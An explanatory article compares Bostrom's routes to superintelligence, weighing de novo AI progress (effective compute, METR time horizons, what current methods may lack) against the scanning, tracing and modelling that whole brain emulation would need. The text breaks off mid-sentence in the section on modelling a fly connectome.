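# Routes to superintelligence: sudden algorithmic breakthrough and whole brain emulation compared

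## What superintelligence is, and the routes proposed to it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives this definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and lists five routes by which such an intellect might come about. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, includes both. Two of the routes are programming or training an artificial intelligence (AI) from scratch and copying a human brain into a computer. The other three are improving living people's brains, connecting those brains to machines, and organising people better.

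Bostrom's definition requires both breadth and a wide margin. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat doesn't meet it, because chess is only one domain, and neither would a machine that was only slightly better than the best people at everything. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of, so an organisation could in principle qualify. Other writers use stricter definitions. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, requires performance that is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. The word "optimal" covers games like noughts and crosses, where nobody can improve on perfect play. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reserves the word "superintelligence" for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He also measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which leaves open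 whether such a system would be conscious.

### Good's argument

The best-known reason for expecting machines to go far past the human level comes from the statistician I. J. Good. According to the chronology in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip people, and Good described a mechanism in 1959. Good (1962), *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They would then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more money. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

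Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed the idea into a few sentences. Chalmers unpacks them roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than any that people can design.
4. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it can design a machine better than itself.
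5. Its successor is a better designer again, and can improve on itself by the same reasoning.

If every machine does what it is capable of, a series of ever more intelligent machines follows. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The term now usually means a large acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Good's argument included no such condition about time. He wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often leave out this proviso, but the excerpt from Bostrom's book on Bookmate includes it.

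The chain rests on several assumptions, even though each step looks modest. Chalmers points out that intelligence must be comparable between very different systems, and that nothing must stop the machines from using their abilities. He calls the possible obstacles "defeaters" and includes disasters, disinclination and deliberate prevention. A participant in the reading group raised another difficulty in the discussion under *SRG 4*, the notes for the following week. An ultraintelligent wasp might be far superior to every other wasp and still be unable to build a simple computer. Similarly, surpassing people at design does not guarantee being good enough at it to take the next step. Endless improvements may also add up to little. For example, gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on never total more than 20.

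Good's steps also include no timescale. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", whose timescale depends on hardware speed. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the infinite series ends after four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would stop the doublings before then. Either explosion could happen without the other, so someone who accepts all of Good's reasoning may still expect the intelligence explosion to take a century.

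### Bostrom's five routes

Good already had a second route in mind. Should machines turn out to have a ceiling, he wrote in 1962, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with specially bred men and women, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. Bostrom's list is longer:

- Artificial intelligence starts from algorithms, data and computing power, and must yield a program that learns, copes with uncertainty and forms concepts better than people do.
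- Whole brain emulation starts from a detailed scan of a human brain, and must yield a computer model that reproduces the brain's own internal causal dynamics, and not only its outputs.
- Improved biological cognition starts from human bodies and genes, and must raise human intelligence well beyond its present range by means such as nutrition, drugs or the selection of embryos.
- Brain–computer interfaces start from a living brain with a machine attached, and must make the pair think much better than the person could with a keyboard and a screen.
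- Networks and organisations start from many people and their tools, and must join them so well that the group amounts to a superintelligent whole.

Bostrom considers some of these routes more promising than others. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams of the book's contents, shows artificial intelligence and emulation as the two routes that can lead to full superintelligence. Biological enhancement might produce a weak form, and the smarter scientists it produced could speed up both machine routes. Bostrom thinks brain-computer interfaces are unlikely to succeed, because implants carry serious health risks and would struggle to outperform the eyes and ears as channels into the brain. He argues that having several paths makes it more likely that one of them will reach superintelligence. A commenter under *SRG 4* replied that there are not that many paths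 and that they are not independent of one another, which weakens the inference.

Neuromorphic AI falls between de novo AI and whole brain emulation. De novo AI is designed and trained from the ground up, while neuromorphic AI borrows working principles from the brain, but neither copies a particular brain. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom gave examples of principles already known: the brain is a neural network, it learns through reinforcement, and it has a hierarchical structure for perception. A few more such discoveries might let programmers build a working system while ignoring most of the biology. He expected attempts at emulation to produce neuromorphic AI before they produced an emulation, since people who study a brain closely enough to copy it will probably learn some of its working principles along the way. Good's forecast was close to neuromorphic AI. He believed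 that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that its designers would first need to understand more about the brain, or human thought, or both.

### Effort and resistance

To compare the routes for speed, Bostrom uses one relation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a later instalment of the reading group's notes, gives as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

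Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Benthall (2017) points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that Bostrom gives no units for these quantities, so any worked example needs invented ones. In this example, a system starts at 10 on some scale of intelligence, and exactly 100 researchers work on it each year. Recalcitrance is the number of researcher-years needed to raise the score by one point, which starts at 100 and halves each year.

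| Year | Researchers | Researcher-years per point | Points gained | Score at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 100 | 25 | 4 | 17 |
| 4 | 100 | 12.5 | 8 | 25 |

With recalcitrance fixed at 100, the score after four years would be 14. The whole difference comes from falling recalcitrance, since the team did not grow and the system did nothing to improve itself. A single good idea could lower recalcitrance more abruptly. If it cut the work needed from 100 researcher-years per point to 5, the same team would gain 20 points in the following year, as much as in twenty years at the old rate.

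In AI, some of the effort goes into hardware and some into methods. Engineers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and they rate machines in FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of computation. An extreme case from code-breaking came up in the discussion under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. The designer of a cipher called Nimbus believed that no attack on it would take less work than trying all 2<sup>128</sup> keys. Less than a year after its publication, cryptanalysis broke it with 256 chosen messages and about 2<sup>10</sup> steps of work. A better method, on the same computers, had cut the labour by a factor of about 3 × 10<sup>35</sup>. (Ciphers that have been around for a long time rarely fall like this, as the participant who gave the example noted.)

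Bostrom's guesses about recalcitrance differ from route to route. Better diet brings steeply diminishing returns. Genetic enhancement should become easier as methods improve and then harder again, and its benefits are delayed until the children grow up. Organisations are very hard to improve: despite vast efforts to do so, the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. Emulation is difficult to judge before the first success, after which recalcitrance would probably fall because researchers could edit software instead of scanning tissue. Recalcitrance might be very low for AI if one last key insight arrives when everything else is ready. Bostrom adds that a new system could quickly absorb what people have already written, and that it would benefit further from a hardware overhang (existing computing power that its owners can turn over to the new method at once).

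He also expects the effort put into improving AI to rise. Human-level AI would attract money and talent, and after a point he calls the crossover, the system itself would do most of the work of improving it. He therefore concludes that AI would likely go from human level to superintelligence within years or much less, though he does not rule out a slow transition.

The relation alone does not establish that conclusion. Benthall shows that if effort grows in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, but if recalcitrance rises in proportion too, growth is linear. He goes too far in claiming that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, since Bostrom expects diminishing returns on several routes and, eventually, for emulations. *Superintelligence 6* raises the more damaging objection that the easy gains on Bostrom's list, such as buying more hardware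 or reading the internet, do not require human-level intelligence, so developers will probably have used them up before reaching it. The language models of the 2020s support this for reading at least, since their developers trained them on much of the public internet while the models were still well below human level.

### Arrival, speed and breaks in the trend

People arguing about superintelligence often conflate when it will arrive, how fast the takeoff will be, and whether a single step will break the trend.

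Good guessed in a 1962 essay that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he gave it better than even odds before 2100. Bostrom, in The Conversation, said he had no strong opinion about the date, and his view that progress beyond human level would probably be quick does not depend on it.

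The takeoff is the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. It counts as fast here if it takes months or less. Bostrom used a finer scale, in which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

A discontinuity is a single step that puts a measure of progress well ahead of its previous trend. Its size can be measured in years of progress at the old rate, so a 20-point jump on a measure that used to gain one point a year is a 20-year discontinuity. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes continuity from speed.

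A fast takeoff can be continuous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The article compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden jumps in height. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may even finish sooner than an abrupt one, because AI helps to produce more AI for much of a smooth takeoff but only near the end of an abrupt one.

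Nuclear weapons illustrate a discontinuity without an explosion in Good's sense. They were far more powerful than any earlier bomb, even though people had paid close attention to the field for a very long time. But the jump did not feed on itself, because a bomb cannot design a better bomb. The same could be true of a new AI method that far outperformed its predecessors but was not much good at AI research.

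### Engineering against insight

Bostrom's account of the routes suggests that people would get more warning of emulation than of artificial intelligence. Emulation, he wrote in The Conversation, would require "very sophisticated technologies, but no new deep theoretical breakthrough". Technicians would preserve a brain, slice it thinly and image the slices. Software would then trace the connections, and a large computer would run the result. Outsiders could follow progress at each stage. He thought the path to artificial intelligence was less clear and possibly discontinuous. Chalmers similarly wrote in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck was finding the right algorithms and that nobody had come close. If AI built from scratch does depend on a new idea, nobody can schedule its arrival, and the world might have little notice.

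Either half of this claim could be wrong. The physicist Richard Jones argues that emulation is infeasible because it would have to simulate the brain down to its molecules. Even if he is wrong about that, emulation also depends on new theory if neuroscientists must first work out which details of a neuron matter. De novo AI may need only more computation and steady refinement of known methods, in which case we could chart its progress about as well as that of microscopes. Researchers also disagree about the promise of emulation. When Bostrom and Müller surveyed them about which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, 0% of the most-cited AI researchers chose emulation, compared with 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence.

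Gradual engineering also does not guarantee a gradual result. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares this to picking a lock. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby, years of improving lock-picking tools would yield no nanotechnology, and then suddenly a great deal. Copying a brain might be similar, since it reuses a finished design. Progress in laboratories could give observers decades of notice, and what computers can do could still change very abruptly.

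## Artificial intelligence built from scratch, and whether it lacks an essential idea

Today's leading AI systems built from scratch are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These are networks of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that take in text and produce more text. How much warning people would get before this route led to superintelligence depends largely on whether such systems still lack an essential idea.

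### How developers make a current system

The first stage is pretraining, which uses text that nobody has to label by hand. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word or a piece of one). The penalty for error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is 3 bits for a probability of 1/8 and 1 bit for a probability of 1/2. An algorithm then slightly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that lowers the penalty, and this repeats over trillions of tokens.

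A network that continues text well does not necessarily solve problems well. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the network attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can compare an answer with the known one or run code against tests. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), developers came to rely on reinforcement learning because it needs less internet text. Earlier progress depended on internet text and expert demonstrations, but the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress past 2028.

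Developers can also use more computation when the finished model is run. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, search the web, or run code and read the output. According to an estimate that MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) cite in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, each such technique can reduce the training computation needed by about a factor of ten, while increasing the computation needed at the time of use by somewhat more than a factor of ten. The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks the tools matter more than the size of the models. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he credits much of the recent advance to code interpreters and checking software, and sees this as support for his long-held view that neural networks need symbolic machinery alongside them.

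### Effective compute

Training computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Since it is best to increase both about equally, a developer with 100 times the computation would train a network ten times as large on ten times as much data. Better algorithms reach the same performance with less computation. Effective compute accounts for both the computation used and the improvement in algorithms, and is defined as the amount of computation an older method would need to match the newer model.

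MacAskill and Moorhouse give the yearly factors. Physical training computation grows about 4.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold, so effective compute grows by 4.5 × 3 = 13.5. Improvements after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning and tools, may add another factor of 3, which makes about 40. The same multiplication works for the four years between GPT-2, which wrote grammatical but mostly empty text, and GPT-4, which could answer difficult questions about law and science:

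| Source of growth | Factor |
|---|---|
| Physical computation, from 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> to 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | about 11,000 |
| Better pretraining algorithms | 5 to 50 |
| Improvements after pretraining | about 20 |
| Product | about 1 million to 11 million |

These are rough estimates. The factor for improvements after pretraining comes from an informal guess by Anthropic, and the 90% interval for annual growth in physical computation from 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn against extrapolating one factor far while holding the others constant.

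Another limitation of effective compute is that it measures each improvement by how much more compute the old method would have needed to match it. This works only if the old method could eventually have matched it. If no amount of compute would have given the old method some ability, the idea that supplied that ability could not be measured this way. Effective compute can therefore rise smoothly for years whether or not an essential idea is missing.

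### How far the route has come

The most widely quoted measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. The 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve, which can take this form:

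probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The newsletter Faster, Please! put that model's time horizon at roughly 16 hours in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because the model could do most of the tasks. Even the 12-hour figure had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had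 measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) followed with a longer suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can now manage tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The original paper found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

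A 16-hour horizon is less impressive than it sounds, because it is the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at about 4 hours. A curve through those two points has k = 1 and gives 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes. That last figure is an extrapolation, since METR has too few tasks to measure it, but it supports Marcus's complaint that employers can learn little about reliability from a 50% standard. The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them, and the people who set the times started without background knowledge. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the human sample was small and drawn from METR's peers, and concludes that the measure has almost no bearing on whether machines will replace knowledge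 workers. That conclusion is too strong, because the same tasks rank models released years apart in the order that their users would.

Records from inside the companies show slower progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents (models that act over many steps with tools) completed rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam calculates that an 80% success rate holds only for tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply.

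Part of that gap comes from METR's use of contractors' working times to measure tasks. Specialists who know their own code may work up to ten times faster than those contractors, so a ten-minute job for them could count as well over an hour on METR's scale. Adjusting for this would still leave a gap of three or four times. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may hand over harder jobs as the models improve. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method, testing six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

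### What might be missing

Hardly anyone denies these failures, but people disagree about whether further work on current methods will remove them. The argument that it will rests mainly on past progress. OpenAI credits *GPT-6 Astra* to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and announced no new kind of learning. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, mention tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. They do not claim that current methods are final, and they count new paradigms among the advances that automated researchers might make.

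People still supply most of the ideas. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's specialists attributed the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra mainly to humans, though one pretraining researcher said an agent had suggested important ones.

**Learning continually.** A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so whatever it learns on a job exists only in the text in front of it and is lost with that text. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models are a dead end because they imitate what people say instead of learning from their own experience. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same complaint to Patel a month later, though he was less dismissive of the models. He thought the remedy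 might take a decade.

Continuing to train a model on new material tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own study notes on a passage and retrain on them. It then answered 47% of questions about such passages from memory, against 33.5% after training on the passages alone, but repeated updates eroded what it had learned earlier. Developers mostly work around the problem with longer contexts and written notes, which can work surprisingly well. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's features for managing context. Good notes can evidently substitute for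 some learning, at least within one game, though a job that lasts for years is a harder test.

**Learning from few examples.** Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, whereas a model may need a vast set of practice problems to get good at one kind of programming. In technical terms, he finds models lacking in sample efficiency, the performance a learner gets from a given number of examples. He thinks the years in which scale alone brought progress are over and the field needs research again.

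GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 counts against the strongest version of this claim, since the model had to work out each game as it played, although it could draw on a huge amount of earlier training. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) instead trained a network of only 7 million parameters on a small set of visual puzzles. The network solved about 45% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark, and beat many far larger language models of the time. But it could only solve puzzles, so the result does not yet show how to build a general system that learns as efficiently.

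**Modelling the world.** A world model predicts the results of an action, so that a system can compare plans before it acts. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text contains too little information to learn one from. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the eyes, about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. He also thinks predicting every pixel of a video is wasteful, and proposes that networks instead predict an abstract summary of what comes next.

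Meta's researchers tested this in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained a network on more than a million hours of video and then on under 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could plan simple pick-and-place movements for robot arms in laboratories it had no data from, though people had to show it pictures of the goal. Language models have had mixed results controlling robots. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that nine of them steered a simulated humanoid in November 2026. All nine navigated a warehouse perfectly, but none put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 trials they got five dishes into a dishwasher. LeCun's supporters can cite the laundry failures as evidence, but the controls may be partly responsible. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised the success of one of OpenAI's Astra models from 5 attempts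 in 10 to 10 in 10, with no change to the model.

**Learning without checkable answers.** Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and often the only score comes at the end. Karpathy objects that this rewards every step of an attempt that succeeds by luck, including the mistakes. When success is hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction, there may be no usable score. Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers.

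METR's November tests included work that takes expert judgement to assess. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are the best recent evidence of a gap that present training does not close by itself. Closing it may not require a new principle, since developers may yet find ways to turn expert judgement into a training signal.

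The history of reasoning models shows why it is hard to distinguish a new idea from an extension of existing methods. Before o1, a critic could fairly have said that language models had no way to think a problem through. Developers gave them one by applying reinforcement learning, a decades-old method, to existing models.

### The hundred-thousandfold gap

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models learn "very roughly" 100,000 times less efficiently than people. They start from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's figure of about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the learning a person does by adulthood. A brain that performed 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, would reach that total. They then suppose that GPT-6 will be as capable as a person and that, if past growth continues, training it will take about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, which is 100,000 times as much.

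The figure is therefore a projection made before GPT-6 Astra existed, and both quantities it compares are uncertain. Training GPT-4 took only about 21 times Cotra's lifetime figure, so the gap depends on which model counts as a person's equal. If the brain's computation were 100 times higher than assumed, the gap would be 1,000, and if it were 100 times lower, the gap would be 10 million. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which gives a newborn a brain already shaped for learning. Karpathy calls pretraining a crude substitute for that inheritance.

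The researcher Steven Byrnes takes the gap between AI and the brain as a sign that brains use a learning method nobody has discovered, and he bases his argument for a sudden new paradigm on this. MacAskill and Moorhouse see the gap as room for improvement. Ordinary progress in algorithms would close it in about ten and a half years at the present 3-fold gain a year, or in about five and a half at the 8-fold gain of their rapid scenario. Progress might stall earlier. If it is equally likely to stop at any of the roughly 17 doublings needed to close the gap, the median gain is about 300-fold. Progress could also continue past the brain's level, because the brain cannot copy one set of connections to many places as software can, and it sees perhaps 10,000 times less data than would be ideal for its size.

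The number fits both readings because it measures the distance but not how many steps it takes. Small steps can add up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, volunteers have cut the time from 45 minutes to under 2 since May 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* counts 82 improvements with a combined effect of 33-fold, an average of about 4% each. AI agents that started from one of the latest records gained at most 1.5%, and the contest's maintainer found many of their ideas unoriginal, though stronger models have appeared since.

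But a faster training run may still need just as many examples. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, while a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen. Past falls in computation costs are weak evidence that this second gap, also roughly 100,000-fold, will close in the same way.

### What researchers expect

Two surveys asked researchers whether scaling is enough. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 480 people working in natural language processing in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the computation and data available this century, would solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% would agree.

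The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, a broader question for a report of March 2025. Some 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth. Both surveys relied on people who chose to answer, and both predate the systems of 2026. The answers also don't distinguish respondents who think AI still needs a dozen modest improvements from those who think it needs a single great discovery. The first group has reason to expect years of visible progress, while the second could be taken by surprise.

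## How a brain would be scanned, modelled and run on a computer

Whole brain emulation would not require finding a missing idea about intelligence. Human brains already learn on the job and from few examples, so a sufficiently accurate copy would do the same, even if nobody understood how. The copy has to match the brain's inner workings as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why matching behaviour is not enough with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

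How much of the inner workings a copy needs is an open question. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the options in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), as a scale of levels from whole brain regions down to quantum effects. For most levels they estimated the computing speed that a human brain would need in real time, and the earliest year in which a supercomputer costing $1 million might provide it. Five of the levels matter most here:

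| Level | What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Which neurons fire, and how strongly they are connected | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion currents in the parts of each neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins as well | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2048 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2111 |

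The first date was too optimistic. The American supercomputer Frontier became the first machine to pass 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s on the standard test in 2022, and it cost around $600 million.

Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report, wrote a companion article for newcomers, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025). It places his standard, "biologically faithful" emulation, between levels 5 and 7. This standard requires a verified wiring diagram of every neuron, neurons modelled in several compartments, chemical signalling, connections that grow and disappear, millisecond timing, and a virtual body. No existing model of any animal meets it.

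### Scanning

A scan that shows individual synapses destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, then cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images to form a three-dimensional volume and traces each neuron from one section to the next.

The scan must be fine enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres, which are about 50 nanometres wide, and the cleft between two neurons at a synapse, which is 20 to 30 nanometres wide. Each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) therefore has to be 10 to 20 nanometres across, and Schons uses 15. Gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between neurons, are only about 2 nanometres wide, so this resolution is too coarse to show them.

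Scanned at a resolution of 15 nanometres, a 1.2-litre brain would produce about 3.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> voxels. At one byte per voxel, the images would fill 0.36 zettabytes, while the world's total storage in 2025 was somewhere between tens and hundreds of zettabytes. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without harming the later tracing. This would reduce the images of a human brain to about 3 exabytes, which large data centres can already handle.

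Imaging time is harder to shorten. Schons cites an estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that 20 electron microscopes running continuously could scan a mouse brain in five years. Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolate from a current American project and estimate that it would take 40 to 50 microscopes. A human brain is about 3,000 times larger, so scanning one in five years would take between 60,000 and 150,000 microscopes.

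Expansion microscopy is the main alternative to electron microscopy. Ordinary light microscopes can't distinguish objects closer together than a few hundred nanometres, so technicians infuse the tissue with a gel that swells. If it swells 20-fold in every direction, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 400 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them. In 2025 a team led by Tavakoli expanded mouse cortex 16-fold and imaged about a million cubic micrometres in 6.5 hours. At that pace, one microscope would need over 300 years to image a whole mouse brain, and about 70 microscopes would need five years. That is no faster than electron microscopy, although light microscopes usually cost less. Size is also a problem, because a human brain expanded 24-fold would occupy 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes.

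The greater advantage of expansion is that technicians can stain the tissue with antibodies that light up chosen proteins, to learn which receptors a synapse has. Electron microscopes show little besides shape. The research organisation E11 Bio also uses proteins to tell neurons apart, using viruses to give each neuron a random combination of 18 marker proteins that works as a barcode. In a small block of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. But the virus has to infect the brain while it is alive, which is not acceptable in a person.

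### Why tracing costs more than imaging

Tracing software makes two kinds of error: it splits one neuron into pieces, or it merges two neurons into one. People have to find and correct these errors, and this proofreading has been the main cost of every large map so far. Suppose the software loses track of a fibre only once in 100,000 sections. A fibre 0.3 millimetres long crosses 10,000 sections of 30 nanometres each, and the software traces it without error about 90% of the time. A fibre one centimetre long crosses more than 300,000 sections, and the chance of an error-free trace falls to about 4%. Large brains have many fibres this long, so an error rate low enough for mapping a fly's brain would be far too high for mapping a human one.

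Proofreaders spent about 19 minutes on each neuron in the first complete map of an adult fly brain. A complicated mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. The table shows the state of the field in autumn 2025, as described by Schons et al. It includes recordings from living animals as well as maps because modellers need both.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map at synaptic resolution | Share of neurons recorded at once | Cost per reconstructed neuron |
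|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete | 50% | $16,500 |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Brain imaged, proofreading under way | 70–80% | $100 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for one female and one male | 1% | $214 |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, mostly not proofread | 1–2% | $1,000 |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 104 neurons proofread | Almost none | No estimate |

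The worm figure is the cost of the original 1986 map in today's money. The 165-fold drop from worm to zebrafish therefore took about four decades, and the mouse figure shows that it does not carry over to bigger neurons. At $100 per neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons thinks 10 cents per neuron is attainable in the long run, which would lower the price to $8.6 billion, comparable to the Human Genome Project or the James Webb telescope.

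Schons is optimistic because of automation. The Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take around 100,000 person-years of labour, but according to Schons, recent results from Google imply that proofreading could be 84 times faster, which would cut this to about 1,200. He estimates that a first mouse map could then cost $200–300 million and later ones $50–75 million each. Nobody has yet demonstrated this speed-up on a whole mammalian brain.

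### From a wiring map to a working model

A map of neurons and synapses, a connectome, is a still picture. To make it run, modellers need a rule for how each neuron turns its inputs into output. One of the simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage V changes according to

τ dV/dt = −(V − V<sub>rest</sub>) + I

Here I is the combined input from other neurons, V<sub>rest</sub> is the voltage without any input, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to V<sub>rest</sub>. When V crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. If the neuron is excitatory, firing slightly raises the voltage of every neuron it connects to. If it is inhibitory, firing slightly lowers their voltage.

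Philip Shiu and colleagues applied this rule to a whole fly brain in 2024. They took more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses from FlyWire, the connectome of a female fly. For any two connected neurons, they set the strength of the connection to

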